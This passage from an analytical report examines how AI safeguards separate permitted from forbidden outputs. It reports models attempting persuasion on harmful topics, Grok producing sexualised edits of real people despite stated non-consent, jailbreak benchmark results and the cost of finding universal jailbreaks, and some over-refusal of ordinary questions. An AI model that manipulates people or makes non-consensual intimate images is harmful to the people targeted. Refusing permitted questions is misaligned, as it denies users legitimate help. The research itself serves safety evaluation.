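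A filter that counted such cues would measure a feature of the writing, but not its effect on people's choices. It would also miss hidden goals. The model pursued one in every conversation, yet when it wasn't instructed to manipulate, 91.2% of its responses contained none of the eight cues. Under DeepMind's definition, rational persuasion requires transparent goals, so a response isn't permitted just because it contains no cues.

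The effect also depends on the audience. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The experiments could not ethically cause serious harm, and some of the measured change may reflect ordinary persuasion, so the results do not show how often a model's messages would meet the EU's conditions.

### Will models argue for plainly harmful acts?

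Some persuasion is forbidden because of what it promotes. A message that urges someone to join a terrorist group breaks the rules even if its sender is open about it and every factual claim is true. In these cases the text usually contains the information a filter needs to classify it correctly, so the filter's errors are harder to excuse.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether models would attempt persuasion when instructed to. Each model was told to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, 100 of them uncontroversially harmful, such as violence and human trafficking. An evaluator model judged whether each reply was an attempt at persuasion, whatever its effect. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 harmful topics, but refused every time the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts. They concluded that the harmful attempts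 clearly broke the companies' policies, so the system's line was far from the policy line for persuasion but close to it for direct help.

Newer models differ widely in how often they attempt persuasion on the harmful topics. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one, so a product setting greatly shifted the system's line on the same topics. Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor had a rate of 35%. The low rates for GPT and Claude show that developers can enforce this part of the policy line.

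The 2025 study also shows how difficult it would be to measure the gap by the strength of persuasion. The researchers told models to write at different intensities and asked an evaluator to identify the level. With GPT-4o as the writer, the evaluator was right 86% of the time when it only had to detect whether there was an attempt to persuade, but 2% of the time when it had to choose among 100 levels. Requiring an exact match on such a fine scale is harsh, and the models may not have written at the intended intensity. Even so, the evaluator strongly favoured certain numbers, such as 85, so its scores would measure distance poorly.

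### An identical message with four verdicts

Suppose a neighbourhood website permits AI-written recommendations only if their claims are true and the account discloses whom it works for. An AI system posts this message:

"In a blind tasting, eight people out of ten preferred the rye loaf from Hill Bakery. Try it this week."

The bakery may or may not have held a tasting with that result. The account may carry the label "Hill Bakery's AI assistant" or the name of an invented shopper.

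| | Account labelled as the bakery's assistant | Account posing as a shopper |
|---|---|---|
| The tasting had that result | Permitted | Forbidden |
| There was no tasting | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The message is the same in all four cases, so the number of word edits between them is zero and the cosine similarity is 1. A filter that checks only the message must treat all four the same way. Permitting the message lets three forbidden cases through, while blocking it also blocks the honest bakery's advertisement. The EU ban would probably not cover any of the four, because buying a loaf of bread does no significant harm, though a false claim could break other consumer rules.

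On this view, when a rule on persuasion depends on truth or disclosure, the same text can be permitted or forbidden, so the textual gap is zero. Neither more training nor a better distance measure can supply the missing fact, as with consent in intimate images.

The usual reply is that a company rarely has to judge one message alone. If an account claims to be a nurse in one conversation and a retired baker in the next, the company can notice a contradiction that neither conversation would show by itself. The EU guidelines allow for this by including cumulative effects and scale among the factors that make harm significant. The company that runs the model may also see the instructions behind the message. In DeepMind's experiments, participants could not see the hidden goal, but it was written in the system prompt. If the bakery's instructions tell the model to pose as a shopper, the complete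 records of the honest and dishonest cases differ by at least a few words, even though the messages are identical.

Rules can also require a message to include some of the missing information. If the website required every recommendation to begin with the sender's name, a filter could block any message without one, though a dishonest sender could still give a false name. For claims about public facts, a filter could search for evidence, as the automated checker did in the political experiments. That checker's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But a search would reveal little about a private tasting at a bakery.

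The reply is convincing when the company can see the deception, but much less so when the sender keeps it out of the company's records. A bakery can tell the model that the tasting took place, request an ordinary advertisement, and post the result elsewhere under a shopper's name. The company's record of that conversation could be identical to an honest bakery's. Someone who runs a downloaded model leaves the developer no record, and such models can be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9 by having a second model choose among its replies, which matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

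## What happened when companies moved the line

Tests record where a system's line lies at one moment, but companies move the line in products that people already use. One well-documented recent case involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own website and app, as well as an account on Musk's social network X, where users can ask it to alter a picture and the result appears in public.

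### Grok's edited photographs

In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Over the following months, users increasingly asked Grok's account on X to undress people in photographs. A newsletter, *When Grok Becomes A Liability*, identifies the main trigger as the "Edit Image" button that X added on December 25, which let any user alter a photo by written instruction without permission from the person who had posted it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that large numbers of complaints were coming in by January 3.

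Use of Grok rose sharply after December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They give two estimates of the share that was sexualised, one of them from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse. Bouchaud (2026) had already made a similar estimate for AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*.

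| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | About 65% |

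Researchers who measure sexualised images also have to choose a dividing line. Their estimates of the total use different dates and definitions, and range from 1.8 million images to just over 3 million.

AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, without a jailbreak. But according to the newsletter, Reuters documented 102 attempts in one ten-minute window, and Grok complied fully with about 21 and partly with seven more.

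X first restricted image creation to paying users, on January 8 according to the New York Times or January 9 according to AI Forensics. On January 14 it announced measures against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The German broadcaster DW reported that these measures also applied to paying users.

On X, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in AI Forensics' first sample to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement the account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

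The restrictions did not extend to Grok's website and app. Desmarais reported for Euronews, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on January 19 and that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some of these may not have broken the rules, because Spicy Mode permitted adult content and some of the people shown may have been invented. But AI Forensics also found deepfakes of political figures and images of people it suspected were minors. Euronews tried one request the next day, and Grok refused it.

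Reuters ran a more direct test, reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating edits. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced such images in 45 of 55 attempts between January 14 and 16, and in 29 of 43 attempts on January 27 and 28. In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable.

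A photograph normally contains no evidence of consent, but the reporters told Grok that the person had not consented, and it often produced the image anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request, so a stricter limit was technically possible, at least when the user admitted the lack of consent.

xAI answered questions from Reuters and Euronews with the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies". X said that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, and Musk had written on January 3 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described such material on Grok's website, which disappeared soon after inquiries. xAI maintained that new safeguards intercepted explicit deepfakes. The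 material is weak evidence against that, since a site can still host images that users made before a safeguard existed.

### A line through a continuum

Clothing covers the body by degrees, with no natural break between a leotard and a bikini. X's rule named one garment and left "revealing" undefined. The images of one-piece swimsuits may mean that the system blocked less than the policy forbade, or that X never intended to forbid them. They also don't show how the filter worked. It could have estimated how much skin the picture would show, or only reacted to the word "bikini", much as the image-editing services in the benchmarks reacted to the wording of instructions.

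The separation theorem requires a gap between permitted and forbidden items. When items vary along a continuous scale, the smallest gap is close to zero wherever the company puts the line. If X had also forbidden one-piece swimsuits, the difficult cases would have been leotards, and if it had forbidden those too, sports clothes.

A stricter rule can still be better, because mistakes near its line do less harm. Allowing a picture of someone in running shorts is less harmful than allowing one of the same person in underwear. But clothing was only a proxy for what the people in the pictures objected to. One woman wrote to the account that she had not given permission, which would have been true however much clothing the picture showed.

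### Why the cause of the fall is uncertain

AI Forensics interpreted the drop from about half to under 10% as a sign that X had installed some safeguards. That is plausible, but its second sample dates from January 13 and 14, and X announced its rule only as the sampling ended. X may have switched on a filter before announcing it, or the earlier restriction to paying users may have caused much of the drop.

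That limit changed who made the requests. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before it and nearly all afterwards. Public pressure was also growing. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and the British regulator Ofcom opened another on January 12. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Some users may have stopped asking because they feared prosecution or had lost interest in the trend.

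We can't tell from the share of sexualised images alone whether a filter blocked edits or users requested fewer of them. Suppose users make 1,000 requests, 500 of them for sexualised edits, and the account fulfils them all. Half of its images are then sexualised. If a new filter stops 460 of those edits, 40 of the remaining 540 images are sexualised, or about 7%. The share would also be 7% without a filter if only 70 of the next 1,000 requests were for sexualised edits.

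A filter probably explains part of the fall, since bikini requests were ignored, but nobody can say how much. To find out, researchers would have needed to send the same set of requests before and after each change, and also to a part of Grok that X had left alone. Reuters sent both of its batches on or after the day of the announcement, so they don't provide this comparison. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second batch reflected a new model, a new policy or chance. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in ten.

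### The EU ban on nudification apps

After the outrage over Grok, European Union lawmakers and member states agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

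The full text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. For intimate images of adults, it makes these facts decisive:

| Fact | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An identifiable real person | Nobody identifiable |
| Realism | A credible, lifelike face, voice or body | A cartoonish or physically impossible body |
| Content | Listed intimate parts, or sexually explicit activity | Partial nudity that shows neither |
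| Consent | No explicit consent to this particular use of AI | Free, specific, informed and explicit consent |
| Effect of an edit | More exposure, or a change in the sexual activity | A new background, a caption, or more contrast or brightness |

A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material and does not depend on consent.

Many of the pictures that caused the outrage would probably fall outside the ban, because a bikini usually hides the listed parts. Some might fall inside it, since exposed buttocks are on the list. X's January 14 rule is therefore stricter than the EU's on this point. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws focused on sexually explicit content would miss such images and others that can be just as violating, such as a picture altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. A list of body parts is a clearer instruction for a filter than the word "revealing", but two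 pictures on opposite sides of the line can still be nearly identical.

For intimate images, the last row of the table answers a question that the editing benchmarks left open. A service that only brightens an existing intimate photograph does not break the ban in that row, although it may break other laws.

The law forbids companies from providing an AI system whose purpose is to make such material. It also forbids them from providing one without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification. The law judges the system as a whole, so one bad output does not prove a violation. Deployers, the law's term for those who put a system to use, violate it only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material, so generating such an image by accident does not count.

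A picture does not show whether the people in it consented, so the regulation requires other evidence of consent. A provider that intends its system to make intimate images of real people must distribute the system in a way that lets the provider collect and demonstrate those people's consent.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, called the new prohibitions rushed and argued that lawmakers should have used the AI Act's existing review process. The regulation cites an urgent need for the ban. Before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that the ban could punish open-source developers for other people's jailbreaks, even if the developers had taken proper precautions. Lawmakers partly addressed this concern by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way a developer released the system. But developers still have to allow for foreseeable ways around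 their safeguards.

Others think the ban covers too little. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight members were live on a site. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification app beside a politician's biography or portrait. The researchers want the rules to cover these pages and the misuse of downloadable models.

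On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. That may reduce access through large platforms, but Shultz and colleagues note that most of the harm is on small sites, many of them offshore. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, so the details of the line may still change.

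### Blocking more than the rules forbid

The regulation lets providers choose their safeguards. Its examples include filters, restrictions on use and cleaning training data, all of which AI companies already use to avoid drawing a fine line between similar outputs.

A safety margin moves the system's line so that it runs between two permitted items. The line is as hard to draw as before, but a small mistake there now causes an unnecessary refusal instead of a harmful output. Boundary Guidance, which has a related aim, trains a model to keep its outputs away from the filter's threshold.

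A wide margin can block many legitimate requests. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused about a sixth of the questions in a medical test. Linder and colleagues object to topic-wide bans because they harm legitimate users in this way. Anthropic has accepted some false alarms at first and narrowed the margin later, as it did with the retrained biology classifier. Fable 5.1 also refused about half as many GlobeBench items as Fable 5.

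For sexualised edits of real people, a wide margin would probably block far fewer acceptable requests. In the public Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues identified, users presented themselves as the person in the picture in only 3.7% of cases. A rule against all such edits would have blocked those requests, plus any that the person shown had agreed to. The figure is rough, partly because people may edit pictures of themselves more often in private.

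### Deciding by who is asking

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for access. Mythos can therefore answer a request that Fable refuses.

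This approach suits cases where two outputs differ only in whether the user is authorised, because Anthropic checks applicants in advance. It disadvantages legitimate users without approval, such as the student teams in the competition study, who might not qualify for a programme meant for established organisations. There appear to be no published figures on how many suitable applicants Anthropic turns away or how long approval takes. Anthropic also can't guarantee what an approved user will do with the answers.

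X's limit to paying users was a much weaker form of restricted access. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability", and a few days later X extended its ban on revealing edits to cover paying users. A payment may help a company trace an abuser, but it is not evidence that the person in a photograph has consented. Restricting access solves the problem of identical outputs only if the company verifies the fact the rule depends on.

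### Removing the training material

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Much of the model's hacking ability probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Similarly, deleting sensitive entries from chemical datasets often failed because models could extrapolate from the remaining entries.

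Unlike a filter or a check on users, removing data still has an effect after people download the model and run it on their own computers. Moonshot made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro public on November 4. But everyone loses the same abilities, so a defender who needs the missing knowledge cannot apply to get it back. Someone with enough skill and computing power can also train a downloaded model on the material Moonshot left out.

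## Whether jailbreak rates differ by type of harm

If a small gap makes jailbreaks easier, attackers should succeed more often where permitted and forbidden outputs lie close together. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction directly. The closest studies compare jailbreak rates across types of harm but don't measure the gap.

### What a fair test would need

Researchers would have to measure the gap between permitted and forbidden outputs in each domain before attempting any jailbreaks. Otherwise, they might judge a gap to be small because the jailbreaks had worked. They would also need a single measure that works in every domain, so they could not use word edits, which don't apply to photographs, or Tanimoto similarity, which doesn't apply to essays. The amount of work left to turn a permitted output into a forbidden one could in principle cover images, molecules, code and messages,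 but it is hard to determine.

Comparing jailbreak rates across types of harm would require the same attackers, time and number of attempts for each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. When *p* is 1%, 392 attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and another scored 31% with one. Safeguards would likewise look weaker in a domain where testers made more attempts.

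The judge that labels the responses must also make mistakes at the same rates in every domain. Let *a* be the true share of unsafe responses, *h* the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. On average,

measured rate = *h* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

A judge that is equally accurate in two domains can make one look much easier to jailbreak, even when the true rates are the same. Suppose that half the responses in each domain are unsafe and the judge is right 80% of the time in both. If it catches 90% of the unsafe responses in the first domain and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the unsafe responses in the second domain and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones, the measured rate is 46%.

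Real judges can disagree by far more than that. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried one type of attack on 50 requests and three models. A program that looked for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the cases as successes, while a language model that assessed the content of the answers counted 2.7%. Of one model's 50 responses, 31 contained no refusal but only restated the request.

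Comparing jailbreak rates across types of harm requires prompts that ask for something the rules forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activity. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the policy plainly permitted. A type of harm tested mostly with borderline or permitted prompts would appear easy to jailbreak even if the models had followed the rules.

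A fair test would also record over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything has a jailbreak rate of zero in every domain.

### Eleven hazards, with and without an attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) meets some of these conditions. MLCommons is a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The researchers sent 264 plain requests (seed prompts), 24 for each of eleven hazards, to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They then rewrote the same requests using known jailbreaks and sent them again. The results cover eleven attacks, each a single message, and leave out a twelfth because of a problem with the judge.

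A panel of language models labelled the responses. For most hazards, a response counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gave material help with it. For privacy and sexual content, a response counted as unsafe only if it gave material help.

The table gives the share of unsafe responses. Maple and colleagues call the rise in the last column the Resilience Gap, which is different from the gap between permitted and forbidden outputs. The "content" group contains the hazards where they consider the text itself to be the harm.

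| Hazard | Group | Plain requests (%) | Under attack (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Other | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Other | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | Other | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.6 |
| Sex-related crimes | Other | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.6 |
| Non-violent crimes | Other | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.6 |
| Defamation | Content | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.3 |
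| Intellectual property | Content | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.6 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Other | 14.06 | 16.05 | 2.0 |
| Hate | Content | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.1 |
| Privacy | Content | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.9 |
| Sexual content | Content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.6 |
| All hazards | | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.6 |

The type of harm made much less difference after a jailbreak than when the request was plain. Rates for plain requests run from 1.56% to 20.31%, a spread of 18.75 points, while rates under attack run from 14.78% to 22.66%, a spread of 7.88 points. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack has the most refusal behaviour to bypass on the hazards that models refuse most often.

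Some of the original spread is probably chance. Each plain rate is based on 192 responses (24 prompts on each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three responses. If every hazard had a true rate of 11%, the lowest and highest measured rates would still typically differ by about 7 percentage points. The fall for sexual content is also too small to mean much.

Attacks that reframed a request raised unsafe rates more than attacks that altered only its surface form.

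The averages also combine very different results from different models. Among the three with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the unsafe rate rose by about 21 points on average. The overall rise was 7.6 points, so the average change for the five larger models must have been close to zero, and the rate fell for three of them. Those whose rate fell may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. The pattern across hazards may therefore mainly reflect the three small models. MLCommons had also used one of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help choose the attack settings, which probably exaggerates its rise.

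### Hazards whose content is itself the harm

The table's grouping allows a rough test of the prediction. Changing a few words can turn a permitted satire into a defamatory claim, for example by replacing an invented politician with a real one. Turning a general account of a weapon into usable instructions normally takes much more text. If that difference holds across the two groups, the gap between permitted and forbidden outputs is smaller for the content hazards, and jailbreaks should succeed more often in that group.

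| Group | Plain requests (%) | Under attack (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five content hazards | 16.25 | 20.49 | 4.2 |
| Six other hazards | 6.77 | 17.11 | 10.3 |

The unsafe rate for content hazards was 9.5 points higher than for the other hazards before any attack, and 3.4 points higher under attack. The attacks raised the rate less than half as much for content hazards as for the others. These figures fit the idea that a small gap between permitted and forbidden outputs causes more mistakes on ordinary requests, much as SafetyPairs found for one model and similar pictures. They give little support to the idea that a small gap makes jailbreaks more effective.

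Maple and colleagues caution that a hazard with a high rate of unsafe responses before the attack has less room to rise. This explains little of the difference here, since even the rate for sexual content could have risen by almost 80 points. In the content group, the rise equals about 5% of the responses that were safe before the attack, compared with about 11% in the other group.

The grouping is a weak proxy for the gap, because nobody measured how large an edit would have changed any of these responses from permitted to forbidden, or the reverse. The gap probably also varies widely within each group. A passage copied from a novel may be an infringement or a lawful quotation depending on who holds the rights, so the textual gap can be zero. Suicide and self-harm is in the "other" group, although a supportive reply and a harmful one may differ by a sentence. Its plain rate is also similar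 to those of the content hazards.

Child sexual exploitation could also belong in either group, because sexual text about children is itself forbidden. Moving it to the content group reduces the difference under attack from 3.4 points to 2.0.

MLCommons also judged every model by a single standard of its own, rather than by each developer's policy. Developers agree more about weapons than about sexual content, which some of them permit for adults. A high plain rate may therefore mean that the developer permits content that MLCommons forbids, rather than that the model had trouble following its developer's policy.

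### Errors by the judge, and missing domains

When Maple and colleagues checked the judge against human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, accepting more false alarms. Nine reviewers agreed well on a first batch of 40 responses, but one person labelled the remaining 819, so the human labels may also be unreliable.

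These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If *f* were 37.9% there, the formula above would give a measured rate of at least 37.9% even if every response were safe, yet no rate in the table exceeds 23%. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been far lower on the benchmark than on the human-labelled set, but nobody has published what it was or whether it varied by hazard.

Modest variation in the judge's false-positive rate between hazards would be enough to distort the comparison. Suppose 10% of the responses are truly unsafe for each of two hazards, and the judge catches 83.6% of them for both. If it wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses for one hazard and 13% for the other, the measured rates are 12.9% and 20.1%. The 7.2-point difference is almost as large as the whole spread between hazards under attack.

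MLCommons kept only requests that had drawn an apparently unsafe answer from at least two of twelve models in an earlier trial. Among those, it favoured requests that most models had handled safely. The plain rates therefore do not estimate how often models fail on typical requests about each hazard.

The benchmark also has limited coverage of the domains compared here. It includes no image editing and has no separate categories for exploit code or persuasion. Its closest category to chemistry is indiscriminate weapons, which covers other weapons too. MLCommons did not test closed models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which their developers protect with guard models.

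### Biological misuse and other types of harm

For closed models, the best-documented difference is between biological misuse and other types of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) measured robustness by how long his team needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many requests of the same type. On one model, this took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other types of harm. This thirtyfold difference is hard to dismiss, even though Davies calls the time a rough measure.

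He attributes it to investment by companies. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* agrees that effort matters most, but adds that types of misuse with fewer harmless applications may be easier to block without losing useful answers. This second explanation relates more directly to the gap between permitted and forbidden outputs.

The institute also compared two leading models, released six months apart, on the same type of harm, biological misuse. The first took ten minutes to jailbreak with an attack that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and needed a new attack. This increase of about fortyfold is at least as large as the difference between biology and other types of harm. The institute credits extra layers of safeguards for the improvement.

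In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit FAR.AI came closer to equal effort by attackers. They ran the same 1,500 attacks against four closed models in five domains: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. No attacks were universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 500 attacks that experts helped design, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

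Results differed widely between companies, even though the attacks and the types of harm were the same. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with its tools cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and would cost more than $14,000 for the two strongest models, if such a jailbreak exists.

The clearest evidence about the effect of defensive effort comes from two versions of Grok. The expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. The distance between a permitted and a forbidden answer about biology is unlikely to have changed much between the versions, so better defences in that domain are the more plausible cause of the drop.

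*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) sorted 520 harmful requests by type and found that models resisted jailbreaks more strongly when the request involved a direct threat to human life. Unequal safety training may also explain this finding. The MLCommons figures are partly consistent with it. The four lowest rates under attack are for child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, violent crimes and sex-related crimes, but weapons are not among them.

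### How defensive effort can hide or mimic an effect

Suppose that, with equal defences, attackers would succeed 40% of the time in a domain with a small gap and 20% of the time in one with a large gap. If a developer works harder on the first domain and halves its rate, both domains show 20% and the effect of the gap disappears from the data. Suppose instead that the gap makes no difference and both domains start at 40%. If the developer cuts the rate to 10% only in the domain with the large gap, the results will match the prediction, even though the developer's defences caused the difference.

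The effort developers put into safeguards may itself depend on the gap between permitted and forbidden outputs. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, gives both as explanations in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Developers started with biology, and in his experience safeguards need about a year of refinement before they are reasonably robust. But he also thinks the line is easier to draw in biology, whereas much legitimate cybersecurity work looks like an attack. A company can put a wide safety margin around biology and inconvenience relatively few customers. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. An equally wide margin around programming would block many paying users of coding agents.

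If Gleave is right, developers defend some domains better partly because the gap there is large, so the gap affects jailbreak rates partly through developers' effort. Correcting for every difference in effort would therefore remove part of the effect under study. But some differences in effort have other causes, such as public commitments on bioweapons, and a researcher who made no correction would wrongly attribute their effects to the gap.

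Comparisons within a single domain avoid much of this difficulty, since similar defences cover both groups. SafeMol compared benign molecules in this way and found no strong link between over-refusal and resemblance to hazardous molecules, but it did not relate that resemblance to jailbreaks. FAR.AI's test did include jailbreaks. Some of its requests asked for harmful technical knowledge without revealing a purpose, while others openly stated a wish to harm people. The openly malicious requests are much further from anything a company would permit, and the models refused essentially all of them when no jailbreak was used. Gleave saw no evidence that they were much harder to jailbreak than the technical requests.

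That is evidence against a strong effect of distance between requests. It is weaker evidence about distance between outputs, because a neutral question and a malicious one can call for the same answer. Developers may also have trained their models less thoroughly against openly malicious requests, since, as Gleave points out, an attacker can usually omit the motive.
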